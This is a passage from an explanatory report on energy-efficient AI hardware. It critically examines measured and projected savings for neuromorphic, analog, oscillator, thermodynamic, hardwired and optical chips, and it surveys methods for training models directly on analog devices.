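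Neuromorphic chips also differ greatly in energy use. Yousefzadeh compares three of them on the same small network. The first Loihi used 372 microjoules per inference, an early version of SENECA used 34, and SpiNNaker2 used 7.1. Loihi used about 52 times as much energy as SpiNNaker2, so a good result for one chip is weak evidence about the others.

In always-on devices, idle power can affect battery life more than the energy used for inference. At 7.1 microjoules per inference, a device making ten inferences per second would use only 71 microwatts on them. If the chip drew 5 milliwatts while waiting, a figure chosen for illustration, idling would take about 99% of the energy.

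NorthPole, too, may first be used outside data centers. According to the website of IBM's Dharmendra Modha, who leads the work on the chip, MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tested it in flight by June 2026. An aircraft has little power to spare, and a chip on board doesn't have many users' requests to process in batches.

### NeuroBench and a fair test

Neuromorphic researchers have long known that their results are hard to compare. Some groups reported synaptic operations per second and others joules per inference or spikes per neuron, and each could choose a task that suited its own chip. In 2023 a group of universities and companies proposed the NeuroBench benchmark to fix this. Kashif and colleagues describe it as having three layers. The task layer sets the problems, which include recognizing small images, processing event-camera data, predicting sequences and controlling movement. The model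 layer allows both spiking and conventional networks. The platform layer covers neuromorphic chips, ordinary processors and GPUs, all of which must be measured on accuracy, delay, power, energy per result and use of the chip's resources. Shared code lets other groups repeat the tests.

NeuroBench makes it harder to pick a favourable task or leave out accuracy. It helps less with the disputes over language models, because the tasks Kashif and colleagues list are small and none involves generating text. A fair test of Loihi 2 or NorthPole against a GPU would need more rules, most of which are suggested by the studies above.

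A test of neuromorphic chips against GPUs should fix the required accuracy and let each chip run whichever model reaches it with the least energy. The MatMul-free model would then have to compete with a smaller transformer of equal quality, which would need less energy than Qwen2. A second test that runs the same network on both chips is still useful, because it separates the chip's contribution from the model's.

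Each side should also use the lowest precision that preserves the score. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) compares a partly spiking language model on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, with the same trained model on Nvidia's RTX 5090. The FPGA used 0.044 joules per generated token and the GPU 0.403, a nine-fold difference. But the FPGA worked with integers, while the GPU worked with 32-bit numbers, its fastest setting in the test though not its most energy-efficient. According to the paper, lower precision can save energy on a GPU even without making it faster.

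Speed and the number of users also need to match. The most informative result would be a curve of energy per token against the delay each user experiences, with both machines tested from one user up to as many as they can hold. A buyer could then choose an acceptable delay and compare the machines' energy use at that delay. IBM's paper comes close to giving such a curve for GPUs but gives only one point for NorthPole.

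Energy should be measured with a meter on the whole server, over a run long enough for the reading to settle. In *Characterizing Energy Consumption in Large Language Models through Design Space Exploration*, Phillips Ortega and Leon-Vega (2026) monitored the power of complete machines running language models. They warn that short runs on accelerators and differences in power draw between machines limit what such comparisons can show. The SpiNNaker2 runs lasted a few milliseconds at most.

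Energy savings have to be measured, because they can't be inferred from the number of operations a chip skips. In *The Sparsity Tax*, Westerink, Sohail and colleagues (2026) simulated three versions of an event-driven core to find out how much energy it saves by skipping zero weights. The savings were smaller than the share of zeros, because the core also has to store and read the positions of the remaining weights. In the most efficient version, each nonzero 4-bit weight carries a 4-bit code for the zeros that follow it, so the format saves memory only if more than half of the weights are zero. In an image classifier, the share of activations that were zero rose from 2% in the first layer to 98% in the last ones, so a figure based on one layer could be far off for the whole network.

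Manufacturing technology is harder to equalize, since nobody will build NorthPole on a 4-nanometre process just for a benchmark. Whether to adjust for the difference depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer needs to know how much energy the chips on sale use, whatever process they are made on. A government or investor deciding whether to fund the next generation needs an estimate of what each design would achieve on the same process, with the adjustment stated separately from the measurement.

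## Simulations and projections of much larger gains

Developers have mostly measured energy savings of less than a hundredfold on language models, but some papers and companies promise a thousandfold, a millionfold or more. Almost all of these larger figures are for hardware that nobody has built. Engineers have to make projections before they spend money on a chip, and a projection can be sound. Its usefulness depends on which parts of the machine it includes and which existing machine it uses as a baseline.

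### How a 1,000-fold gain becomes 2.5-fold

Many projections cover only one component. Suppose a new component takes over work that uses a share *f* of a system's energy, and does that work with *s* times less energy. If nothing else changes, the saving for the whole system is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a component that used 60% of a system's energy (*f*) becomes 1,000 times more efficient (*s*), the new system uses 40% of the old energy for the unchanged parts and 0.06% for the improved one. The overall saving is about 2.5-fold. It would still be about 2.5-fold if the component became a million times more efficient, because the unchanged parts would still use 40% of the old energy.

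| Share of energy that the component replaces | Overall saving from a 1,000-fold component |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5-fold |
| 90% | 9.9-fold |
| 99% | 91-fold |
| 99.9% | 500-fold |

The American Institute of Physics news item *Hybrid convolutional neural network yields energy-efficient approach with analog first layer* (2026) reports energy use "thousands of times less" than that of current approaches. However, the analog oscillators replace only the first layer of an image-recognition network, and a reader could easily mistake that layer's saving for the whole network's. If the layer used a tenth of the network's energy, eliminating its energy use would save only 10%.

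### Attention in cells that leak

Crossbars with fixed weights don't reduce the energy for reading the key-value cache. In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) designed a lower-energy way to store and read the cache using gain cells. A gain cell holds a value as charge on a small capacitor, and a transistor turns the capacitor's voltage into a current without draining the charge. Writing a cell takes about 10 nanoseconds and doesn't wear it out quickly, so the chip can add the data for every new token, which a chip with phase-change memory can't do.

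In attention, a language model compares the current token's query, a list of numbers, with a stored key for each earlier token. It then adds up those tokens' stored values, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match best. In the gain-cell design, the query enters a first array, which holds the keys, as pulses whose lengths represent its numbers. The currents in the array add up to one score per stored token, and a circuit turns each positive score into a new pulse. These pulses drive a second array, which holds the values. The signal stays analog between the arrays, and a simple counter measures the output, so the design avoids analog-to-digital converters that use a lot of power.

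The team simulated the circuits with standard chip-design software, then modelled their behaviour in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Attention covered only the latest 1,024 tokens, and each stored number had 3 bits. Perplexity was 1,757 when the team first transferred its retrained weights to a model of the real cells, which don't multiply exactly. Rescaling each layer cut it to 21, and further training made the results comparable to those of ordinary GPT-2.

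The 2024 preprint claims up to 100 times lower delay and up to 100,000 times less energy than GPUs, while the version published in a journal in 2025 claims up to 10,000 times less energy. This difference hardly matters for a whole language model. In the earlier token budget, with 100 users and a 100-megabyte cache for each, reading the cache took 4 of the 4.7 millijoules per token. Eliminating those 4 millijoules would cut the total energy per token 6.7-fold. With a single user, reading the weights takes 40 millijoules, so eliminating the cache reads would reduce the total by only about 10%.

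The cells also leak. In the ordinary silicon version, a stored voltage falls to 37% of its initial value in 5 milliseconds. If the rest of the model needed a millisecond per token, a key would fade that far after five tokens, but the window is meant to hold 1,024. Leroux and colleagues base their floor plan on newer cells made from oxide semiconductors, which can hold a value for up to several seconds. Each user would also need separate cells. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, one user's window would fill about 19 million cells.

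### Images from simulated oscillators

Un-0 is an image generator that a startup called Unconventional AI released in June 2026. The company hopes eventually to run AI on about a thousandth of the energy that today's machines need. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes a model made of thousands of oscillators, each with a phase θ that shows how far it is through its cycle. The phases follow the Kuramoto equation:

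dθ_i/dt = ω_i + K_i1·sin(θ_1 − θ_i) + … + K_iN·sin(θ_N − θ_i)

Here ω_i is the oscillator's natural frequency, and K_ij is how strongly oscillator *j* pulls on it. Two oscillators are enough to show what the couplings do. If each pulls on the other with strength K, the difference between their phases, φ, changes at the rate

dφ/dt = (ω_2 − ω_1) − 2K·sin φ

If the two frequencies are equal, a positive K brings the oscillators into step and a negative K makes them settle half a cycle apart. If the frequencies differ by more than twice the size of K, the oscillators never settle.

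Training adjusts the couplings and frequencies of all the oscillators so that their patterns correspond to pictures. To generate an image, the program starts the oscillators at random phases. A smaller group, set to a pattern for the desired category, such as "volcano", pulls the rest towards a suitable arrangement. After a fixed time, a decoder translates the phases into pixels.

Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower score is better. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* reports that on ImageNet 64×64, a set of small photographs, the FID fell from 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators to 6.74 with 16,384. That is roughly the quality of BigGAN and iDDPM, two well-known early generators, when they first appeared. The Next Web's *Unconventional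 AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* compares the results to Stable Diffusion, which is too generous. The company says that conventional generators still produce better images with fewer parameters.

Un-0 runs as a simulation on ordinary digital hardware. The Next Web notes that Unconventional AI has not built a physical chip and that the thousandfold saving is only a projection. The company nevertheless writes that Un-0 "validates" the idea that modern AI can run more efficiently on physical hardware. The simulation supports the narrower claim that coupled oscillators can learn to produce recognizable pictures. It does not measure how much energy a physical version would use.

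A chip would face problems that the simulation avoids. If every pair of oscillators has its own coupling in each direction, 16,384 oscillators need about 268 million adjustable connections, but the largest programmable crossbar chips hold fewer than 100 million weights. Manufacturing would also leave the oscillators with slightly wrong frequencies. In the two-oscillator example, a frequency error as large as K shifts the final phase difference from zero to 30 degrees. The decoder would also use energy, and if it used 1% as much as a conventional generator, the whole system could use at most 100 times less energy than that generator.

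### Computing with thermal noise

Thermodynamic computers use the random motion that other analog chips try to suppress. Their circuits approximately follow the Langevin equation:

dx_i/dt = −μ·(∂U/∂x_i) + √(2μkT)·η_i(t)

Here x_i is a voltage, U is the energy of the circuit, μ sets the speed and η_i is random noise. The first term pushes the voltages towards low energy, and the second shifts them at random. If left to run, the circuit visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−U/kT), so engineers can set which states are likely by choosing the couplings in U.

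*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) presents a small thermodynamic computer that has been built, the first to work with continuous quantities. The machine draws samples from bell-shaped distributions and does linear algebra, but generating images would require changes to the hardware.

So far the image generation has taken place in digital simulation. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes a training method that lets pictures of handwritten digits dissolve into noise, then finds the couplings that would make the reverse process most likely. A simulated circuit with those couplings starts from noise and settles into digit-like shapes. 3DTested's *Thermodynamic computing could slash energy use of AI image generation* puts the potential saving at a factor of ten billion, far above the figures for most other designs. It also reports that the researcher,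 Stephen Whitelam, expects considerably lower energy use for some tasks but warns that competitive image generation is a long way off.

Gains this large are possible in theory because the thermal energy kT is only about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The digital MAC in the token budget used roughly 70 million times as much. But a working machine also has to set the couplings and read out the result. One conversion at 2 picojoules, the illustrative value used earlier, takes nearly 500 million times kT.

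*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) tries to account for such an interface and still estimates a theoretical energy saving of about ten million times. It proposes a thermodynamic version of the network inside a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator. A small digital circuit of 2,560 parameters strengthens a signal that would otherwise be 2,600 times too weak. The evidence that this works is a similarity of 0.9906 between the design's output and the correct one, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. At that similarity, the error is still about 14% as large as the output itself, and it could build up because a diffusion model typically repeats its calculation 20 to 50 times per image. The paper concludes that "the remaining work is engineering", but the machine has not yet been built or shown to make good images.

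Other designs use the physical hardware only for random sampling. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1 draw the samples, but a neural network on a GPU calculates the probabilities at every step. The GPU's energy use therefore limits the total saving, however little energy the random circuits use.

Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware*, moved both kinds of work to an analog processor, again in simulation. They say a model based on Langevin dynamics runs well over 1,000 times faster on it than on data-center hardware. Compared with a GPU, their timings support this for only one of the two main operations. Drawing new samples took 21 microseconds, about 1,950 times faster than the 41 milliseconds it took on Nvidia's A100. Updating the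 weights took 788 microseconds, only 18 times faster than the A100's 14 milliseconds. Doing each operation once would be 68 times faster in total.

The same operations took more than three seconds each on a Google TPU, at least 78 times as long as on the older A100, which suggests the code was poorly suited to the TPU. Dalgaty and colleagues give no energy figures. Their processor has 10 gigabytes of analog memory, enough for five billion 16-bit values. This capacity is about 1,200 times that of IBM's HERMES chip, whose cores achieved only 3 to 4 bits of precision.

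### Spiking networks that exist only as operation counts

Researchers who design large spiking networks seldom have a neuromorphic chip that can hold them, so most estimate energy use by counting the additions the spikes would cause and multiplying by 0.9 picojoules, the energy of one addition on an old 45-nanometre chip. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on such networks from 2023 to 2026. Thirteen used this method or a close variant, and none reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware.

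The method favors spiking networks. It assumes that a conventional network uses 4.6 picojoules for each multiply-accumulate, so a spiking network appears to save energy as long as it sends fewer than five spikes per value. When memory access is included, as in the calculation based on Davidson and Furber's figures, the limit drops to about 1.4 spikes per value.

Oh and Lee wrote a simulator that also counts the energy used in reading weights, sending messages between cores and waiting for the slowest core, as well as the power that chips draw when idle. They estimate that three published spiking transformers would use at least 10 to 26 times their reported energy on Loihi 2, and 30 to 78 times under less favourable assumptions. The main reason is that each spike makes the chip read a weight from memory, which takes about 26 times as much energy as adding it. The advantage over conventional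 networks wouldn't necessarily shrink by the same factor, because the usual method also leaves memory out of the conventional networks' energy use.

Richter and colleagues' projection is more credible because it starts from hardware measurements. They changed the MatMul-free language model that had already run on Loihi 2 so that more of its intermediate values are zero. Before each matrix product, a filter sets every value between −Δ and +Δ to zero and moves the others closer to zero by Δ. The model learns a separate Δ for each product during training, while a penalty pushes it to produce more zeros. The filter keeps the rare large values that language models depend on. This removed up to 76% of the multiply-accumulates with little loss of quality.

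The projection assumes that the chip draws constant power and gets faster as it skips more work. If ρ is the share of operations it skips, the ideal gain is 1/(1 − ρ), or 4.2-fold when it skips 76%. Richter and colleagues project gains of up to 5.4-fold for generation and 3.5-fold for prefill. The generation figure exceeds the ideal gain, so it must depend on more than the average number of skipped operations, perhaps on messages that the chips no longer send to each other.

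They also project 37 times the throughput and 16 times less energy than a comparable transformer on a small GPU. The energy figure appears to be for reading a short prompt. Dividing Loihi 2's measured 3.7 millijoules per prompt token by 3.5 gives 1.06 millijoules, compared with 17.9 on the Jetson for a 500-token prompt. With a 16,000-token prompt, the Jetson needed only 5.3 millijoules per token, which would reduce the advantage to fivefold. In generation, the projected advantage over the Jetson is about tenfold, though the Jetson was running a better model.

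### Weights fixed in metal

A more drastic way to save energy is to make a chip that can run only one model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a digital chip of this kind for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion weights.

The design uses 4-bit weights, which can have only 16 values. Inputs that share the same weight *a* don't need separate multiplications, because a·x_1 + a·x_2 = a·(x_1 + x_2). Each artificial neuron in this model has 2,880 inputs. The chip sorts them by weight into 16 groups, adds up each group and multiplies 16 times instead of 2,880. Metal wires connect each input to its group, so the wiring encodes the weights and the chip never has to fetch them from memory.

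Storing the weights in the wires also lowers manufacturing costs. Factories print each layer of a chip through a photomask, an expensive template. A straightforward hardwired design would need more than 200 sets of masks, at a total cost of about $6 billion. Liu and colleagues put the weights only in the upper metal layers, so all 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 masks. They estimate that the first version would cost $184 million to develop and each new set of weights would cost $44 million.

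They predict that their detailed layout would produce 249,960 tokens per second and 36 tokens per joule, which they say is 5,555 times the speed and 1,047 times the energy efficiency of an H100. These ratios imply that the H100 produced only 45 tokens per second and used 29 joules for each. In IBM's tests, an H100 running a model with 3 billion weights produced 406 tokens per second for one user and about 3,300 for 16 users. Although gpt-oss-120b is much larger, it uses only about 5 billion of its weights per token, so a well-run H100 should produce far more than 45 tokens per second. The design would still save a great deal of energy, but the thousandfold figure depends on a very weak baseline.

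The predicted cost advantage is much smaller than the energy advantage. Over three years, the hardwired system would produce 8.57 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s if its owner replaced the weights every year, and 12.65 times as many otherwise. If this calculation also assumes that an H100 produces 45 tokens per second, one that produced about 390 at the same cost would cancel the 8.57-fold advantage. Wright and colleagues add that hardwiring the weights does not help with the key-value cache. They put the power saving of an existing hardwired chip, from the startup Taalas, at roughly tenfold.

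### Weights fixed in glass

Wright and colleagues propose going further, with what they call physical foundation models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as GPT-5. In their proposal, a material's structure would hold the weights permanently, and its physics would do most or all of the calculation. A fixed chip made little sense when every task needed its own network. But one model now serves many tasks, and developers release new versions about once a year. Wright and colleagues argue that manufacturers could release new hardware at the same pace.

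Giving up programmability saves space. A programmable memory cell can be more than ten times as large as a read-only one, and it also needs circuits for writing data. The difference is greater in optics. A patterned surface the size of a 300-millimetre silicon wafer could hold over a trillion fixed elements, while the largest programmable light modulators have about ten million.

Their worked example is a long block of glass. Its refractive index, which determines how fast light travels through it, varies from point to point, and each cube about a micrometre wide holds one weight. A trillion weights would fill about one cubic centimetre. A laser pulse carries the input as a pattern of light. As the pulse travels, the variations in the glass scatter it and make it interfere with itself, and detectors at the far end read the result.

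Weak light would perform only a single matrix multiplication, whereas a neural network also needs nonlinear steps. The design therefore uses pulses so intense that they change the refractive index of the glass as they pass, an effect that depends on the input. The peak power this takes is roughly

P_peak = λ·A / (n₂·L)

where λ is the wavelength, A the cross-section of the glass, L its length and n₂ a measure of how strongly the glass responds to light. For a trillion weights, Wright and colleagues calculate 44 million watts for a trillionth of a second. That is 44 microjoules, which they round up to 100. If the block keeps its proportions as it grows, A/L rises only with the cube root of the number of weights. Digital energy rises in direct proportion to that number, so the projected advantage grows with the size of the model.

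| Weights | Size of the glass | Energy per pass, glass | Energy per pass, digital | Projected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 0.1 millijoules | 1 joule | 10,000-fold |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 1 millijoule | 1,000 joules | 1 million-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 10 millijoules | 1 million joules | 100 million-fold |

The digital baseline of 1 picojoule per weight is reasonable. Scaling the earlier token budget to a trillion weights, without the key-value cache, gives 0.7 joules per token at a batch of 100 and 40 joules for a single user. But the baseline assumes that a digital model uses all its weights for every token, which many of the largest models don't.

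The figures for the glass are much less certain. Wright and colleagues call their estimates for the surrounding electronics rough guesses, probably not accurate to within a factor of ten. They also assume that very little light escapes, which is harder to achieve in a longer block.

The glass also has no memory, which is a larger problem for language. The trillion-weight version takes in about 10,000 numbers at a time, roughly what a large model uses to represent a single token, so information about earlier tokens would have to come from somewhere else. Reading it from a 100-megabyte cache in ordinary memory would take 4 millijoules, 40 times the energy of the pass through the glass, and would reduce the overall advantage from 10,000-fold to about 245-fold. Wright and colleagues hope that the physics of the material could eventually replace attention as well, but they acknowledge that early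 versions might leave attention to digital processors, which would be a severe bottleneck.

### The route to a quadrillion weights

Wright and colleagues suggest that fixed hardware could reach 10¹⁵ weights, about a thousand times as many as today's largest models have, and perhaps 10¹⁸. Training may be the hardest step, because developers would have to find good weights by simulating the material on digital computers, and simulating light in glass takes far more calculation than multiplying matrices. Wright and colleagues expect that somewhere between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ weights, even efficient simulations will require too much computation to be practical.

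One way around this would be to connect about 1,000 blocks of a trillion weights each and train only a digital "manager" that decides which blocks to use. Small manufacturing differences would make the blocks behave differently, so the manager could search for those better suited to particular tasks. The system would have 10¹⁵ weights in total, but a thousand imperfect copies of one model contain much less independent information than a single model trained with that many weights. The paper also suggests using existing blocks to help design larger ones, or materials whose internal structure changes as they learn.

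Manufacturing is another open problem. Factories are good at making flat chips, but this design needs a precise three-dimensional pattern throughout a metre of glass. No simulation will match the finished block exactly, so each copy may need its own small digital network to correct its output. Defects could ruin a block, and developers could do little about errors found later without replacing the hardware. Differences between copies would also make safety testing harder, because a test of one wouldn't fully cover the others.

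There is also no obvious electronic version. Wright and colleagues considered fixed crossbars and found that the energy per pass could grow in proportion to anything from the matrix's width to the fourth power of its width, depending on the assumptions. They think losses in the wires make the fourth power most likely for very large matrices. They left electronic designs out of their table, noting that such calculations "can be maneuvered to yield promising scaling behavior". The lack of an electronic version matters because they hope to put large models in phones and robots, and they expect the lasers and detectors to make the optical version too bulky for that.

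GPUs will improve in the meantime. Wright and colleagues expect a large advantage even over the GPUs of 20 years from now, if GPUs improve less than 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, GPUs would improve about 3,300-fold over the 20 years, and the 10,000-fold advantage at a trillion weights would shrink to threefold. If energy efficiency instead keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the historical pace that Ho and colleagues cite, the remaining advantage would be about 60-fold.

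### Projections that hardware has tested

Few projections can be compared with a later measurement. The clearest case is the language model on Loihi 2. It used 405 millijoules per token when measured on 24 chips, compared with an estimate of 59 millijoules based on one chip.

Oh and Lee adjusted their simulator to match a published Loihi 2 measurement of a network that steers a car. When they adjusted it to a second workload instead, the two settings differed by only 15%. But on a third workload, which removes noise from audio, the chip used 11 to 22 times as much energy as the simulator predicted. The simulator's energy figures for the spiking transformers may therefore also be too low, even though it includes many of the losses that simpler estimates leave out.

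Oh and Lee found that even two published reports of the same Loihi measurement differ sevenfold, because only one counts the ordinary processors built into the chip.

Errors of this size matter most for modest projections. A 10,000-fold saving divided by seven would still be about 1,400-fold, provided the projection covers the whole machine. But the 5.4-fold gain that Richter and colleagues expect from sparsity is smaller than the error in the earlier estimate for the same model on the same chip, so it could disappear when someone runs the sparse version.

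## Experiments in training models on this hardware

Almost every chip described so far ran a model trained elsewhere, usually on GPUs. Katti and colleagues report that most neuromorphic processors still work this way, although Loihi and SpiNNaker can also train on the chip. Moving training to low-energy hardware could save a great deal of energy. *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model from 2023, took about 100 days at 24 megawatts, or roughly 58 gigawatt-hours. Analog training experiments have been far smaller. One of the largest, which IBM published in 2018, used a mixture of real phase-change cells and simulated circuits to train networks of up to 204,900 weights, about one five-millionth as many as in a trillion-weight model.

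### Why training is harder than inference

Training has to rewrite the weights many times, whereas inference only reads them. In backpropagation, the standard method, the network's error on each example travels backward through the layers, so that each layer gets a signal showing how its outputs should have differed. Every weight then changes slightly:

ΔW_ij = −η · δ_i · x_j

Here x_j is the layer's input *j*, δ_i is the error signal at output *i*, and η sets the size of the step.

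A crossbar can in principle carry errors backward, because voltages applied to its output wires produce the corresponding weighted sums on its input wires. But the chip needs precise converters on both sides of the grid, and it must store each layer's values until the error arrives. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* that crossbars built for inference lack these circuits.

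Training is harder with memory cells. Falcone and colleagues at IBM measured 32 resistive cells, which change their conductance when a voltage pulse rearranges defects in an oxide layer. When the team checked the conductance while adjusting it, a cell needed an average of 11 pulses to get within 2% of its target and 89 to get within 0.2%. That is practical when loading a finished model onto a chip, but not when updating the model after every batch of training examples. Without checks, the steps in conductance were coarse and erratic. About 22 average steps covered a cell's whole range, the random variation in a step was 90% as large as the step itself, and downward steps tended to be larger than upward ones.

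When upward and downward steps differ in size, a weight can drift even when it should stay still. Suppose a weight *w* can lie between −1 and 1, an upward pulse adds 0.05 × (1 − w) and a downward pulse removes 0.05 × (1 + w). At w = 0.5, one pulse in each direction should cancel out, but the weight ends up at about 0.45. Repeated pairs pull it to zero, the cell's symmetry point, where the two steps are equal. If the weight is too low and 60% of the pulses therefore go up, it settles at 0.2, however high the right value is. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) analyses this bias mathematically and confirms it in simulations.

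### Training on GPUs and transferring the weights

The established method avoids these problems by training on GPUs, often with the simulated noise described earlier, and writing the finished weights to the chip once. IBM's speech model, with 45 million weights, is one of the largest networks to run on real analog chips this way. *Analog Foundation Models* extended noise training to language models, but *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that such analog studies have covered only models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

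Retraining a whole model for each type of chip is expensive. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, instead keep the original weights fixed on the analog arrays and train a small addition:

W′ = W + U · V

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. U and V can be much thinner. With a width of 8, for example, they have 65,536 weights between them, or 0.4% as many. Li and colleagues also reshape the inputs to reduce errors, and they save up small changes until a cell with a limited number of levels can record them. They tested the method on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and reshaping the inputs improved training under analog noise. No analog chip has room for either model, so the noise was presumably simulated. The models' original weights still came from conventional training.

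### Updating the weights in place

Engineers at IBM developed a way to change all the weights in a crossbar at once. Each input wire carries random pulses at a rate proportional to x_j, and each output wire carries random pulses at a rate proportional to δ_i. A cell's weight changes only when pulses on its two wires coincide. If one wire is active in 50% of the time slots and the other in 20%, they coincide in 10%, so the grid itself performs the multiplication in the update formula.

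Uneven cells spoil this scheme if the pulses act directly on the weights. The Tiki-Taka family of algorithms therefore collects the changes elsewhere first. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, describe the steps of its second version:

1. Coincident pulses add each example's changes to an auxiliary crossbar, A. The crossbar that holds the weights stays as it is.
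2. Every few examples, the chip reads one row of A and subtracts each cell's symmetry point, which it has stored as a reference.
3. A digital circuit adds the result to a running total for each weight.
4. When a total passes a threshold, the chip sends one pulse to the matching weight and resets the total.

The pull towards the symmetry point is now useful because it erases random fluctuations in A but not consistent changes in one direction. According to *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, a Tiki-Taka algorithm provably reaches a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error, whereas plain in-place training does not.

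The second version needs accurate references. In simulations by Rasch and colleagues with cells of 20 levels, reference errors of 5% of the range raised the error in the learned weights from about 5% to 9%. A newer version periodically flips the sign of the updates and flips it back when reading A. If the true signal is *g* and the reference error is *o*, the chip reads *g* + *o* in one period and *g* − *o* in the next, so the error cancels. The most advanced version, AGAD, also replaces the stored reference with a running average of A's recent values.

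Rasch and colleagues estimate that AGAD would update a 512-by-512 crossbar in about 62 nanoseconds per example, roughly 50 times faster than a design that calculates the changes digitally. All their accuracy results are simulated. Most come from networks of 77,000 to 235,000 weights, and one brief test used a network of 4.3 million.

Falcone and colleagues used their measurements to simulate AGAD on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got 96.9% correct, against 98.3% with ordinary training. Experiments on real cells are far smaller. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, September 2026) reports the first implementation of AGAD in hardware. The largest task was to learn a two-by-two matrix. The mean squared error was 0.005, or a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a respectable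 result for cells with only about nine levels each, but the experiment tested the mechanism rather than a useful network.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge several overheads. Each cell needs four transistors, which makes it about four times as large as a cell with one. AGAD also stores three digital numbers for every analog weight (the running total, the average and the reference). These take 6 bits each, or 18 in total, which is more than a digital chip needs to store an 8-bit weight, although digital training also stores extra numbers. The team expects this digital work to use most of the energy.

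Other groups are working on the cells' limited precision. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) spreads the learning over several crossbars of low-precision cells, in simulations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) uses molecular cells with 14-bit precision. In a simulation of these cells, a network reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST, close to the 96.1% it reached with ordinary arithmetic. But the network had only 640 weights, and the digits were shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

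### How quickly training wears out the cells

In Rasch and colleagues' simulated training on MNIST, the busiest cells in A received between 0.5 and 4 pulses per example, while the busiest weight cells received fewer than 0.0004. If the same rates held for a language model trained on ten trillion tokens, with each token counting as one example, the busiest cells in A would need to survive 5 to 40 trillion pulses, and the busiest weight cells 2 to 4 billion.

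Published tests stop far short of this. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) applied 1.5 million pulses to each of four resistive cells, with a full reset after every 5,000. The cells still responded properly at the end, so the test didn't reach their limit. The pulses were also unusually gentle, at less than one volt.

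Rasch and colleagues suggest building A from a different kind of memory. Capacitors could work because they tolerate frequent writing, and although they leak, A has to hold its contents for only 100 to 1,000 examples. The original kind of memory would then be needed only for the weight cells, which are written to much less often.

### Physics-aware training

In *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) described a training method that works for almost any controllable physical system. The real device processes each example, and a computer compares its output with the right answer. The computer then uses a digital model of the device to estimate how each setting affects the output, and adjusts the settings accordingly.

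The digital model used in physics-aware training can be fairly rough, because the error is measured on the real device. Suppose the right output is 0.8, the model predicts 0.7 and the device produces 0.9. Training on the model alone would raise the output, moving the device further from 0.8. Physics-aware training uses the measured 0.9, so it lowers the output.

*Training physical networks like neural networks* describes experiments with light pulses in a crystal, an electronic oscillator and a vibrating metal plate. A harder task, sorting pictures of clothing, was done only in simulation. Renaudineau and colleagues also split the work between hardware and a computer when they trained a chip of memristors (resistive memory cells) to tell four species of bear apart. The chip multiplied inputs by weights, a computer calculated the changes to the weights, and the chip applied them. Over five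 runs, a one-layer network averaged 69.5% correct, ranging from 65.3% to 76.7%.

Physics-aware training is a good way to correct for a device's imperfections, but it can't save much training energy. In an ordinary network, the forward pass accounts for about a third of the arithmetic in training. Even if the device did that part using no energy, the computer would still have to do the other two-thirds and build the digital model.

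### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation uses the physics of the device for the backward pass as well. It suits machines that settle into a low-energy state, such as networks of resistors or coupled oscillators. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes two phases. In the free phase, the machine receives only the input and settles. In the second phase, a weak force nudges the output towards the right answer, and the machine settles again. In a common version, where *s* is a unit's state and β is the strength of the nudge, each connection then changes by

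ΔW_ij ∝ (s_i·s_j after the nudge − s_i·s_j before it) / β

When the nudge is small, this difference approximates the change backpropagation would calculate. Each connection needs information only from the two units it joins, so the hardware doesn't need a separate circuit to carry errors backward.

But the difference is small. If the product rises from 0.30 to 0.32, a reading error of 0.01 in each phase could cancel it. A stronger nudge makes the difference easier to read but makes the approximation less accurate. The machine also has to settle twice for every example.

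In 2024, Jérémie Laydevant and colleagues used equilibrium propagation to train a D-Wave machine on handwritten digits. The machine is an Ising machine, a device whose two-valued units settle into low-energy patterns. *Optical Implementation of Equilibrium Propagation Using Spatial Photonic Ising Machines* (2026) applies the method to an Ising machine that uses light. *Training of physical neural networks*, a 2025 *Nature* review by Momeni, Rahmani and Scellier, describes the whole field of analog physical networks as confined to small laboratory demonstrations.

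### Local learning rules

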